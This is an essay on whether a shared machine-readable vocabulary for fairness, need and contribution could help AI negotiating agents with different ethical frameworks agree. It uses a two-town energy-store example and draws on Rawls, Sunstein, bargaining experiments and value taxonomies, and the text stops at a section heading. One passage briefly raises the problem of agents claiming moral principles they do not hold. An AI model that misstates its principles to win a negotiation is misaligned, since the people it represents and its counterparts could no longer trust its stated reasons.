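# Whether a shared formal language for fairness, need and contribution could let AI systems with different ethical frameworks negotiate

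## The proposal and the example used throughout

Automated negotiation is the field of computer science in which software agents reach agreements for people or organisations by exchanging offers. Most of these agents bargain over money. As people hand more of their affairs to AI agents, some of the bargaining will raise questions of justice as well as price, for instance when several households have charged a shared battery and all want to draw on it the same night. Their agents may have been built by different companies and given different ethical frameworks. An ethical framework is a set of principles by which an agent ranks ways of dividing something or rules some of them out. Utilitarianism, for example, favours whichever division does the most good in total. An agent "holds" a framework only in the sense that its designers or owners set it up to judge divisions that way.

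The proposal is to give AI agents with different ethical frameworks a shared, machine-readable vocabulary whose definitions they all interpret in the same way. It would cover the considerations people appeal to when they divide things, such as fairness, need and contribution. An agent could then give a reason for its offer ("this party should get more, because its need is greater"), and the other agent could check the claim, weigh it by its own principles and make a counter-offer. Neither would have to accept the other's ethics first. The hope is that agreeing on a vocabulary is easier than agreeing on a moral theory. That seems plausible, but how much a shared vocabulary would help depends a good deal on how much of the original disagreement was about vocabulary.

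### Why separately built agents might fail to agree

Game theorists formalize the worry as a bargaining problem, a situation in which several agreements are better for every party than no agreement, but the parties prefer different ones. For example, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one wants to hear Bach and the other Stravinsky. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which for the friends is an evening apart.

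Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, assign points to an asymmetric version of this game. If both players choose Bach, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. An agent that maximises the total will pick Bach, since 5 is more than 4. An agent that maximises the lower of the two scores will pick Stravinsky, since 2 is more than 1. Both principles are reasonable, and either concert leaves both players better off than no concert, but if each agent follows a different principle, both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning disagreement over the principle for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They represent each principle by a welfare function, a formula that gives every outcome a single score.

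They also ran the experiment, training learning agents in pairs and then matching each agent with a partner it had never trained with. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the new pairs typically still cooperated. In the lopsided bargaining games, performance fell a little when the new partners had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. The agents were small reinforcement learners playing simple games. They knew each other's payoffs in full and could communicate only through their moves. The result therefore shows that the failure can happen, but it is only weak evidence of how often it would happen between language-model agents that can explain themselves. The proposal in effect assumes that explaining would help.

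Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating that bet outright in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Earlier schemes for trustworthy bargaining between machines had the agents reveal their source code or their utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes), which Edelman and colleagues think works only for narrow kinds of agent. They suggest that agents built on language models could instead make commitments to one another in terms of values. On their account, a value carries information about the outcomes an agent cares about and the norms it will follow in a wide range of contingencies, so each side could search more broadly for deals that serve both sides. They offer this as a research direction and do not test it. The questions they leave open include how to stop an agent from claiming principles it does not hold, which looks hard because a language that makes sincere moral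 claims easy to state also makes it easy to state insincere ones.

### From Leibniz to value-aware agents

The hope that a good notation could end disputes is more than three centuries old. The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a "universal characteristic", a system of written signs in which each simple idea would have its own sign and each complex idea would be a combination of them. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012 translation) explains that he modelled it on algebra, where people reason by moving signs about under fixed rules and a fallacy shows up as a mistake in the calculation. In a letter of 1677, Leibniz wrote that such signs would let people reason in metaphysics and ethics more or less as they do in geometry, because the signs would fix thoughts that are otherwise too vague. He blamed much of the endless disputing among scholastic philosophers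 on the ambiguity of ordinary words. With determinate signs instead, he thought, two philosophers who disagreed could take up their pens, say "Let us calculate!" and settle the matter.

This proposal has a gap, because calculation forces two disputants to the same answer only if they start from the same definitions. The limit follows from Leibniz's own reply to Thomas Hobbes, who held that truths which follow from definitions are as arbitrary as the definitions. Leibniz granted that people may choose their signs and define words as they please, but insisted that they cannot then choose the consequences. Every deduction, in Couturat's summary, is relative to its premises, and the premises include definitions. If one disputant defines a just share by need and the other by contribution, both can calculate correctly and still disagree. Leibniz had some reason to expect disputants to converge,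 because he thought that the relations between signs correspond to a real order among ideas. Anyone who doubts that there is such an order for justice has less reason to expect this.

Computer scientists later took up a more modest version of the plan. *Fetch.ai* (2025), a paper on the architecture of a commercial agent platform, describes efforts to write ontologies for software agents, which are structured vocabularies that ensure agents use each term with the same meaning. An ontology for online trade might define "product", "price" and "customer", so that agents from different platforms interpret each other's messages consistently. However, traders rarely disagree about what a customer is, so these terms were easier to define this way than "fair" would be.

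A separate line of research concerns value-aware agents, which *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as agents that explicitly represent human values and can reason with and about them. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, an undated position paper, sketches one design. A human designer ties each value to a goal, and the agent can grade how well that goal is met, preferably on a scale from complete neglect to perfect compliance. When somebody proposes a new norm for the group, each agent predicts what the group would do under it, grades the predicted result against its goals, and compares the grades with its own ranking of the values. The agents then negotiate over which norms to adopt. Designers may tie the same value to different goals in different agents, and the paper predicts that very mixed groups would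 struggle to agree and might fail altogether.

These two lines of work have been only partly combined. According to *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), research on automated negotiation still deals mainly with prices, resource allocation and financial gains. Even studies that elicit users' preferences do so in terms of price, which leaves out ethical preferences that might lead an agent to seek a different kind of deal. More recently, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) attempts to supply the missing part with a formal model. Each individual's reasons refer explicitly to values, such as wellbeing, and carry weights, so that one person's reason can defeat another's within a common framework. The model does not yet include a dialogue in which agents challenge each other and revise their positions over several turns, and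 a negotiation would need something like this.

### Two towns and an energy store

Two neighbouring towns, North and South, share an energy store that now holds 90 units. Each has an AI agent to negotiate for it.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy the town needs | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Energy the town put in | 30 | 60 | 90 |

North's agent holds that need should decide the division, and South's agent holds that contribution should. The store releases nothing until both agents accept a division, so the disagreement point is zero units for each town, and any split that gives something to both is better for both than no agreement. The towns together need 30 more units than the store holds, so no split can meet both towns' needs. Both agents accept all the figures in the table. Each agent's principle favors its own town, as principles in real disputes often do, but we assume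 that both agents are sincere and would keep their principles even if those principles favored the other town.

The example simplifies an arrangement that already exists. In France, people formed 883 local energy communities between 2021, when the country's legal framework took effect, and 2025, with an average of ten consumers and two producers in each. Each community has to choose a mechanism for deciding who gets the locally produced electricity and at what price. Couraud, Robu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness of Energy Distribution Mechanisms in Collective Self-Consumption Schemes* that members often lack guidance on which mechanism fits their values. AI agents could plausibly control the drawing. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes simulations in which four language-model agents share a community reserve, each with its own meter readings, a view of the reserve and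 the objective of keeping its own supply going. Those agents fail to coordinate and take so much that they defeat their own purpose. The agents for North and South also disagree about what a good division would be.

### Contested concepts and division rules

Both towns' agents understand the word "fair", but fairness is a contested concept, meaning that its competent users disagree about how to apply it. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Distributive Justice*, a lecture on self-governing groups of software agents, quote Aristotle's principle that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment, in proportion to the relevant similarities and differences. Both agents could accept this principle, but they disagree about which differences are relevant. Pitt and Mertzani take their candidates from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found seven in the history of thought about justice: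 equality, need, productive contribution, effort and sacrifice, socially useful service, supply and demand, and ability or merit. Rescher considered each of them inadequate alone. Modern theories of justice similarly all begin from the moral equality of all humans, as *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) points out, but they differ in the kind of equal treatment they derive from it.

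A division rule is more specific than any of these principles, because it is a formula that turns facts about the parties, such as their needs and contributions, into shares. For example, the French grid operator's default rule gives each consumer local electricity in proportion to their current consumption. One ethical framework can support several such rules. An agent that cares about need might divide the store in proportion to need, or might first bring both towns up to some minimum. Agreeing to divide the store by need would therefore not settle how many units each town gets.

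The choice of principle matters in practice. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024), a study of where to build power plants and similar equipment, found that the fair distribution differed significantly depending on the principle of justice the modellers applied.

### Four things the parties can share

When people say that negotiators need "common ground", they may mean that negotiators need to share words, measured facts, a rule or an outcome.

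Two agents share a vocabulary only when they attach the same definitions to the same terms. Suppose North's agent counted everything the town would use on an ordinary day as need, while South's counted only heating and hospitals. Both could say "North needs more" and mean different things. The agents in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* can likewise use the same name for a value while each attaches a different goal to it.

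Parties share measured facts when they accept the same readings as well as the same definitions. French energy communities have shared facts about electricity flows because the grid operator supplies meter data for every member at fifteen-minute intervals. Need is harder to measure. Couraud and colleagues could write a formula for need-based fairness, but they left it out of their simulations because data on income or energy vulnerability are often unavailable. Parties can therefore agree on a term's definition without having an agreed value for it.

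Sharing a rule means accepting the same formula for turning facts into shares. Pitt and Mertzani present an algorithm that scores agents on several of Rescher's grounds and combines the scores using weights that the agents can vote to change. They regard the result as objectively fair "if everyone agrees on the legitimate claims" and on how to adapt them. That condition is demanding, since North and South disagree about which claims are legitimate.

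An outcome is only a pair of numbers, the units North gets and the units South gets. Two agents can accept the same pair for different reasons, one because it covers enough need and the other because it gives enough weight to contribution. They would then have a deal without a common rule, and might have to negotiate again next month when the figures change.

As the example stands, the two agents share the words and the facts but not a rule or an outcome. A shared language supplies words, and it can help with facts by specifying what the towns should measure. Its advocates still have to show that it brings the agents closer to an outcome, and to establish whether the agents must share a rule to reach one.

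## How much the parties have to agree on

People who disagree about justice still manage to divide things, so they must have ways to do it without a common theory. Courts are a good place to look for them, because judges have to decide cases even when they disagree on first principles. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes how the United States Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter enough crime to justify the punishment, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission adopted neither theory and instead started from the average sentences judges had imposed in the past, giving specific reasons wherever it departed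 from them.

### Agreeing on cases

Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this kind of settlement an incompletely theorized agreement. The parties accept a result, usually with a modest reason for it, without agreeing on which general theory would justify it. For example, people who want to protect endangered species may believe that humans have duties to nature, that rare species keep ecosystems stable, or that some of them will yield medicines. They can support the same law without agreeing on which reason is right.

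The theory can be incomplete at different levels. People may agree on the general principle that murder is wrong but disagree about how it applies to abortion. They may agree that governments must not discriminate by race but disagree about why, and about whether affirmative action counts as discrimination. Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on who wins a particular case and on a low-level rule that explains the result. A rule is low-level, in his sense, if nobody claims to derive it from a large theory and it is compatible with more than one.

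Legal rules often work this way. Officials can apply a statutory definition of "disability" to decide who receives benefits without having a theory of which disabled people deserve what. A shared language would do something similar for a word like "need". However, the officials can agree so easily only because a legislature has already chosen the definition, and two negotiating agents have no legislature to choose one for them.

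*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) also describes a tactic in which people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. The agents for North and South could stop arguing about whether need matters more than contribution and ask whether the hospitals should have power on the coldest night of the month. North's agent would say yes because the need is urgent. South's agent might also say yes, because the towns paid into the store partly as insurance against such nights.

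Sunstein gives seven arguments for settling disputes like this, and some apply to software better than others. One is that judges have little time and limited capacity for theory. That matters less for an agent that can work through a long moral argument in seconds, although speed doesn't help two agents agree if they start from different premises. Another is that people show each other respect by leaving their deepest commitments alone, which presumably matters more to the agents' owners than to the agents. The argument about what the losers lose seems to apply best. When a ruling avoids grand theory, they "lose a decision, but not the world", because they can use their own theory again next time. The people of South could probably accept a bad month more easily than a finding that contribution never counts.

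Sunstein grants that none of this makes the result good. The Sentencing Commission may have built the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges into its guidelines. Two agents that agreed to divide the store as the towns had always divided it would run the same risk.

### Agreeing on principles for different reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) observes that people in a free society will go on holding incompatible religious and moral doctrines, and that only oppressive state power could make them all accept one. He therefore asks them to agree on something narrower, a conception of justice for society's main institutions that does not rest on any one of those doctrines. An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing doctrines all affirm this conception for their own moral reasons.

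Rawls's example has three parties. One has a religious faith that leads to a principle of toleration. Another derives the same liberties from a general moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third does not derive the political principles from anything wider and thinks they are normally enough by themselves. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems, since people can reach the same conclusion from different premises. Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, applies the idea to civilizations, which would agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing on why they are right.

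Sunstein says his own proposal concerns people who disagree on general principles but can agree on individual cases, whereas Rawls is more interested in people who disagree on particulars but can agree on abstractions. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, holds that agreement is crucial both on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", for making constitutions, and on particular practices, for living under them.

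The two towns could agree on a case, such as 50 units for North and 40 for South this month, or on a principle, such as each town always getting at least half of what it needs before the rest is divided. With the present figures, this minimum would give North 40 units and South 20, leaving 30 to negotiate. The one-month deal is easier to accept because it doesn't commit either town to anything later. Whether they can agree on a principle depends on whether their frameworks permit some of the same divisions, both now and under next month's figures.

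Rawls also thinks agreement on principles is worthless unless people agree on how to apply them. Without common guidelines for inquiry and rules for assessing evidence, they will have no agreed way to tell whether an institution satisfies the principles. They also need an agreed basis for comparing how well off different people are. This supports the case for a shared language better than anything in Sunstein's account does, because it implies that even people who accept the same principle need agreed tests and measurements. If North and South agreed on the half-of-need minimum but measured need differently, they would disagree again on the first cold day.

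He also argues that utilitarian calculations about whole institutions are so complex and speculative that citizens with conflicting interests would be very suspicious of one another's results. He concludes that an argument about justice should be sound and that, if possible, the public should be able to see that it is. This concern also applies to Leibniz's hope of settling disputes by calculation. AI agents could do much longer calculations than citizens can, but the people of North and South would still have to trust the answer.

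### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Advocates of agreement without shared foundations often cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. According to the Catholic Herald, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled in *Man and the State* that people with sharply opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights, and had said, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why." He concluded that people could share convictions about action without sharing the theory behind them. Some retellings, such as Lewis's, present the remark as Maritain's explanation of how people agreed on the Declaration itself.

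According to Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, however, Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration. He was connected with a survey by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) reports that in 1947 the agency sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires about the philosophical basis of human rights to institutions and prominent individuals, and received about sixty replies. A committee of experts drew up conclusions and sent them to the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was responsible for the Declaration. Most of the commission's members apparently did not know that the survey was taking place. The commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, against circulating the report to member states or using it in the drafting.

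Some replies to the UNESCO survey also did not support the claim that all cultures share the principles of human rights. The British critic Herbert Read wrote that the words themselves "cannot be interchanged internationally without ambiguity and misunderstanding", objecting to the vocabulary as much as to the values. Goodale, who collected the survey papers in *Letters to the Contrary*, also found refusals in the archives, including one from a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union who thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. Later writers cited the survey as proof of the claim, which Goodale considers implausible.

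So Maritain's remark describes one kind of agreement well, but it is weak evidence about how the Declaration came about. The Declaration still shows that governments with very different doctrines can endorse one list. But the list is abstract, and people who endorse an abstract right can still disagree about what it requires. Agreement of that kind would not settle a negotiation over a battery, which has to end in numbers.

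### Whether such agreements last

Rawls worried that an agreement might be a modus vivendi, something like a treaty between two hostile states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would not currently benefit them, and each is ready to break it when circumstances change. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that rulers should repress heresy, so they tolerated each other only where neither was strong enough to do otherwise. Rawls's test for whether an agreement is more than a modus vivendi is whether a party would keep to the terms if it became dominant.

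The towns could easily fail this test. Suppose South builds a second battery and no longer needs the shared store. Its disagreement point is now much better than zero, while North's is not. South's agent will keep to the half-of-need minimum if it accepted it on principle, but will ask for new terms if it accepted only because the alternative was a town without power. It can make that request in purely moral terms, since its argument from contribution has not changed. An outsider who saw only the messages could not easily tell whether South won new terms because of its argument or because of its second battery.

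Rawls doubts that every ethical framework can pass. He thinks utilitarianism quite possibly cannot, at least without some revision, because restricting some people's liberties might sometimes maximise total welfare. The same difficulty applies to any agent that simply maximises a score, since it can endorse a rule only as long as the rule gives the highest score. Rawls hopes utilitarians can support the principles indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare in the long run.

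Basu (2021) replies in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* that Rawls underrates self-interest. Drawing on formal models of democracies that sustain themselves without any appeal to principle, she argues that people who calculate only their own advantage can still restrain their demands, compromise and keep an agreement after the balance of power has shifted, provided the institution gives them enough reason to stay in. A town that breaks the deal, for example, might lose access to the store for the following year. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it is encouraging for engineers, who can design penalties more easily than they can verify motives. But it depends on the stronger party still having something to lose, and it does not answer the complaint that the terms were unfair from the start. Some of the other theorists Basu discusses, however, think that peace or managing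 conflict is reason enough to value a truce.

A truce can also become an arrangement that the parties value. Rawls thinks this happened with religious toleration in Europe, which people first accepted as the only alternative to civil war. In his account, the change depends on the fact that most people have never worked out how their politics follows from their religion or philosophy. They can come to appreciate an arrangement because it works, learn to trust the others who keep to it, and then adjust their religion or philosophy if they notice that it conflicts with the arrangement.

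AI agents may differ from people in this respect. An agent whose framework is a fixed formula has no such looseness, so years of successful cooperation would not change its principles. An agent built on a language model might be looser, but the owners of North's agent may not want its idea of justice to drift towards South's. Evidence that human agreements deepen with time is therefore weak evidence that agreements between AI agents would too.

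### What people choose in experiments

The philosophical accounts explain how people can agree without a common theory, and experiments give some idea of how often they manage it and what gets in the way. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey put students into groups of five and asked each group to choose a principle for distributing income. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The choice had to be unanimous. The experimenters then assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them accordingly, so nobody knew their own class while arguing.

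The groups reached agreement, and a large majority chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income, the principle Rawls had defended. A guaranteed minimum is an attractive compromise because it appeals both to people who care about the worst off and to people who care about the total, and because a group can adjust how high it is. The groups that chose it had to agree on the amount as well as the principle. But the students had an advantage that the towns lack, because each student might have ended up in any position. North's agent represents a town already known to have the greater need.

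Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, looked at people who do know their position. Each participant in their experiment first received a rate of return, either double or fourfold, that the experimenters had assigned by chance, and then chose how much money to invest. The experimenters paired the participants, and each proposed a division of the pair's total earnings. Suppose one player invests 200 kroner and gets it back fourfold, while the other invests 100 and gets it back twofold, so that they have 1,000 to divide. Three views of fairness give three answers:

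| View | What should count | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing but equality | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | What each chose to invest | 667 | 333 |
| Libertarian | What each one's investment produced | 800 | 200 |

Cappelen and colleagues estimated from the proposals that about 44% of the participants were strict egalitarians, 38% liberal egalitarians and 18% libertarians. No view had a majority, even among students at one Norwegian business school. The liberal egalitarians and the libertarians both wanted to reward contribution but meant different things by it. The same question could arise about the 60 units that South put into the store. South may have contributed that much because it bought more solar panels, which looks like a choice, or because it has more sun, which looks like luck.

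People also tend to reach the view that suits them. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the same papers from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each predicted what a judge had awarded, and then they tried to negotiate a settlement, knowing that delay would cost them both money. When the students learned their roles before reading, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle.

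These students shared a language and had identical evidence, yet many still could not agree. They differed in whether they knew which side they were on while they interpreted the evidence. This suggests that negotiators should fix their definitions early, before anyone can tell which side a definition will help. North and South would have found it easier to define "need" before they installed the meters. In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, and the rate of failure fell from 35% to 4%. A protocol could require the same of AI agents, although these results don't show that agents have the human bias. Agents might lack it, or might acquire a stronger version from being trained to please the party they represent, and only experiments with the agents themselves can settle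 that.

Past entitlements matter too, even when they can no longer be enforced. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2005), Gächter and Riedl had pairs of people take a general knowledge quiz, and the winner earned a claim to the larger part of a sum of money. The sum then turned out to be too small to cover both claims, and the two had to bargain over what was left. If they failed to agree, they got nothing. Although the claims were no longer enforceable, they still influenced the opening offers, the concessions, how long the bargaining took and whether the pair agreed. Gächter and Riedl call such a claim a moral property right.

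The two researchers later compared what people judge to be fair in this situation with what bargainers accept. In *Dividing Justly in Bargaining Problems with Claims* (2006), people who had no stake preferred to divide the money in proportion to the claims. Actual bargains came closest to a rule that gives everyone an equal share, except that nobody receives more than they claimed. If we treat the towns' needs as their claims, the proportional rule gives North 60 and South 30, and the other rule gives North 50 and South 40. So even when a survey has found the principle that people endorse, a negotiation between the same kind of people may well produce a different division.

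People may accept less than an equal share. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, asked online participants to imagine being pirates sharing treasure. Participants called their share acceptable in 85% of responses when it was worth at least an equal fraction of the whole by their own valuation, and in 78% when it could fall short of that by up to the value of one item. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants judged their shares less favourably when offered a swap with another pirate than when asked whether the share was acceptable. An agent that reports that its owner "accepts" a division should therefore state which question the owner answered.

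In their review of earlier work, Hosseini and colleagues report that people thought an algorithm's proposed division significantly fairer when they could change it, but that explaining the procedure and the outcome had no such effect. This gives some reason to doubt that explanation will bring parties together. Hosseini and colleagues also report that people favour different principles when they consider the question in general and when they consider a concrete example. Both Sunstein and Rawls would expect something like this, and it means a designer cannot ask people for their principles in the abstract and assume the answers will hold for a particular battery.

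### What people who share a resource count as fair

People who have shared something for a long time may have principles for dividing it that experimenters didn't think to offer in the laboratory. In *Equity in environmental governance*, Gurney, Mangubhai and colleagues asked residents of six Fijian villages to judge five ways of dividing payments that the villages received collectively for looking after a marine protected area: equally, by need, by customary rights, by the fishing income each person had given up, or by involvement in managing the area. The residents rated customary rights the fairest and forgone income the least fair. Research on conservation has tended to favour equality or forgone income, so an expert designing a scheme from the literature could well have chosen the principle that the villagers considered least fair.

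Farmers in south-western France gave a similar answer about irrigation water. Kervinio, Ouvrard and Reynaud (2024), in *Fair allocation rules for the commons*, found that the farmers were strongly attached to historical rights and rejected water exchanges. Kervinio and colleagues think the farmers may have been defending the status quo or may have cared about procedure, such as the right to organise themselves. They also think that attitudes could change with reasoning or with how the question is framed.

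A shared language built around need and contribution could not express these views. If North had drawn 50 units a month from the store for twenty years, many of its residents would probably see that as a reason to continue, though past use is neither a need nor a contribution. An agent that could not express the claim would either drop it or disguise it as something else. This is evidence about which terms to include, but it does not show that a customary share is just, and Sunstein's caution about building old prejudices into new rules also applies here.

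### How the United Nations shares its costs

The member states of the United Nations have very different views, yet they have turned a contested idea into a formula and kept using it. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly decides how to divide the organisation's expenses among the 193 members. The Assembly's rules base each state's share broadly on its capacity to pay. Capacity to pay can't be measured directly, so the states negotiate a definition, and they review the resulting scale of assessments every three years.

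The calculation starts from each state's share of the world's gross national income, the total income of its residents and companies. The other elements then adjust that share:

| Element | Current setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base period | Average of results for three and six years | Smooths out sudden changes in income |
| Debt adjustment | Deduction based on external debt | Lowers the shares of indebted states below the high-income level |
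| Low-income adjustment | 80% gradient below world average income per head | Lowers the shares of poorer states and raises those of others |
| Floor | 0.001% | Every state pays something |
| Ceiling for the least developed countries | 0.01% | Protects the poorest states |
| General ceiling | 22% | Limits the largest contributor |

The low-income adjustment reduces the share of any state whose income per head is below a threshold, which is the world average. A state with half the average income is 50% below the threshold. The gradient is 80%, so the state's share falls by 80% of 50%, which is 40%. States above the threshold make up the difference.

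Under the scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22%, China about 20% and Japan about 6.9%. China's share rose from about 15.3% in the previous three years because its share of world income had grown, while the elements of the formula stayed the same. The states had agreed on how to respond to new figures before the figures arrived. The towns could do the same by agreeing on a rule as well as on this month's split.

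Delegations argue about the elements of the scale. A delegation that wants poorer states to pay less can ask for a steeper gradient, and another can calculate what this would cost it. Neither has to say what rich countries owe to poor ones, or agree on whether a discount for poverty is a matter of justice, charity or prudence. This resembles what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it.

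The general ceiling, by contrast, is hard to derive from capacity to pay. It benefits only the United States, whose share would otherwise be higher. The Assembly lowered it from 25% to 22% in 2000, after the US Congress had made the payment of American arrears depend on a reduction. The formula makes this concession easy to see, but it did not prevent it. Rawls's worry about power therefore applies more to the ceiling than to the other numbers in the table.

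AI agents could test thousands of settings for a formula like this in the time a delegation takes to read one proposal. But the states belonged to an organisation with authority to decide, used agreed statistics, and began each review from a scale already in force. AI agents may lack these advantages, and two that meet for the first time would need someone to supply the data, a starting formula and a list of the numbers they are allowed to change.

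## Choosing a form for the shared language

To negotiate over the store, North's agent must be able to send a claim such as "North should get 60 of the 90 units, because it needs twice as much energy as South", and South's agent must be able to work out what the claim means and whether it is true. Both agents therefore need a common form for writing claims, and engineers have proposed several.

| Form | What agents can state in it | What it leaves open |
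|---|---|---|
| Value taxonomy: a diagram that runs from a general value down to tests a computer can run | What an agent means by "fairness", and how much each part of it matters to that agent | Whose diagram a group should use |
| Ontology: a formal list of concepts and the relations between them | That an agent follows a norm, breaks it, or faces two norms that conflict | Which norms are right |
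| Message standard: a fixed set of message types | That a message is an offer, an acceptance or a refusal | What the message means by its moral terms |
| Natural language with structured values behind it | Almost any reason a person could give | Whether both agents read the words in the same way |

### Value taxonomies

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) develops its model with the example of uHelp, an app on which people ask others in their social network for everyday help, such as lending chairs for a party. The first community to use it was a group of single mothers, who understood fairness as balanced give and take and wanted to keep out members who asked for help and never offered any. A later community supported older people, who mostly ask for help without volunteering, so balanced give and take went against its values. It understood fairness as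 an even division of work among the volunteers.

A value taxonomy puts both ideas in one diagram. "Fairness" is at the top, narrower concepts are below it, and properties are at the bottom. A property is a statement that a computer can check, such as that the tasks are spread almost evenly over the volunteers. Arrows run from each general concept to its more specific versions. A specific concept can have several parents, so "equal treatment" can come under both equality and social justice. Some concepts may have no property yet. The uHelp diagram includes "fair reward", but nobody has written a test for it.

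Each item also has an importance, which in the uHelp example is a number from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). The importance of a general idea must be some kind of average of the importance of the ideas directly below it. Someone who called fairness vital but every specific version of it trivial would break this rule, and a computer could detect that.

When the context changes, people keep the diagram and change the numbers. In the uHelp illustration, the community for older people assigns an importance of 0 to balanced give and take and 0.9 to even workloads. A common diagram can also spread ideas as well as record them. The single mothers then notice even workloads in the diagram, like the idea, and assign it 0.7, alongside 0.8 for their original idea.

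To judge how well some behaviour fits a taxonomy, the computer works out how far the behaviour satisfies each property, multiplies each result by the property's importance, adds up the products and divides by the number of properties:

alignment = sum of (importance × satisfaction) ÷ number of properties

Suppose a community satisfies balanced give and take to degree 0.5 and even workloads to degree 0.9, and gives them importances of 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each degree by its importance gives 0.5 and 0.45, and the alignment is their average, 0.475.

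Because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance, this community would score only 0.75 even if it satisfied both properties perfectly. A score of 0.7 could therefore be nearly perfect for one agent and mediocre for another. The scores show which divisions a given agent prefers, but they aren't comparable between agents.

For the two towns, a simple taxonomy of fairness might look like this:

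- Fairness
  - Meeting need
    - Property: the towns' shares are in the same ratio as their needs
  - Rewarding contribution
    - Property: the towns' shares are in the same ratio as the amounts they put in

These properties are provisional, since need and contribution could each be defined differently. The need property assigns 60 units to North and 30 to South, and the contribution property assigns 30 to North and 60 to South. Suppose the towns measure how well a split satisfies a property by the fraction of the store that goes to the town the property assigns it to. A 45–45 split puts 15 of the 90 units in the wrong town under either property, so it satisfies each to degree 75/90, or about 0.83.

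| Division (North–South) | Satisfaction of the need property | Satisfaction of the contribution property |
|---|---|---|
| 60–30 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 45–45 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 30–60 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

North's agent gives need an importance of 1 and contribution 0, and South's agent does the opposite. If each agent leaves out the property it considers irrelevant, North's scores the divisions by the middle column and South's by the last.

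The agents can now agree on every number in the table and disagree only about importance. This seems like progress, because neither can accuse the other of misusing the word "fair". The model also has a notation for what one agent believes about another's values. North's agent could use its own copy of South's taxonomy to predict how South will score an offer before making it. If North's residents appealed to twenty years of past use, their agent could add "customary use" to the diagram. South's agent could give it an importance of 0 but would still know what the claim was.

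But the taxonomy doesn't determine a division. Osman and d'Inverno say that there is no universal taxonomy for fairness. They leave how a group should agree on one to future work, though they suggest voting, negotiation and methods that combine individual ratings. Combining the ratings would not help the towns much. If a mediator averaged the agents' ratings and gave each property an importance of 0.5, all three divisions in the table would score the same, because moving a unit from one town to the other lowers the satisfaction of one property by exactly as much as it raises that of the other. A different measure of satisfaction could break the tie, but then who got the energy would depend on which measure was chosen.

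The averaging also makes it hard to state a right. A property can refer to an action as well as an outcome, so an agent could include "nobody draws from the store without consent". But in an average, good results on other properties can make up for a violation, which people who believe in rights usually deny. The general model doesn't specify how to combine properties, so a designer could choose a stricter method.

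The model has had some practical use. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes a partnership with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona that is using the model to define the doctors' four principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and to develop software that gives feedback on medical decisions. Osman and d'Inverno also worked with firefighters and found that values in Costa Rica were "categorically different" from those in Catalonia. In these projects, each taxonomy describes a community that already works together. Dividing a store between two agents with rival taxonomies would be a harder test.

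### Ontologies for norms and values

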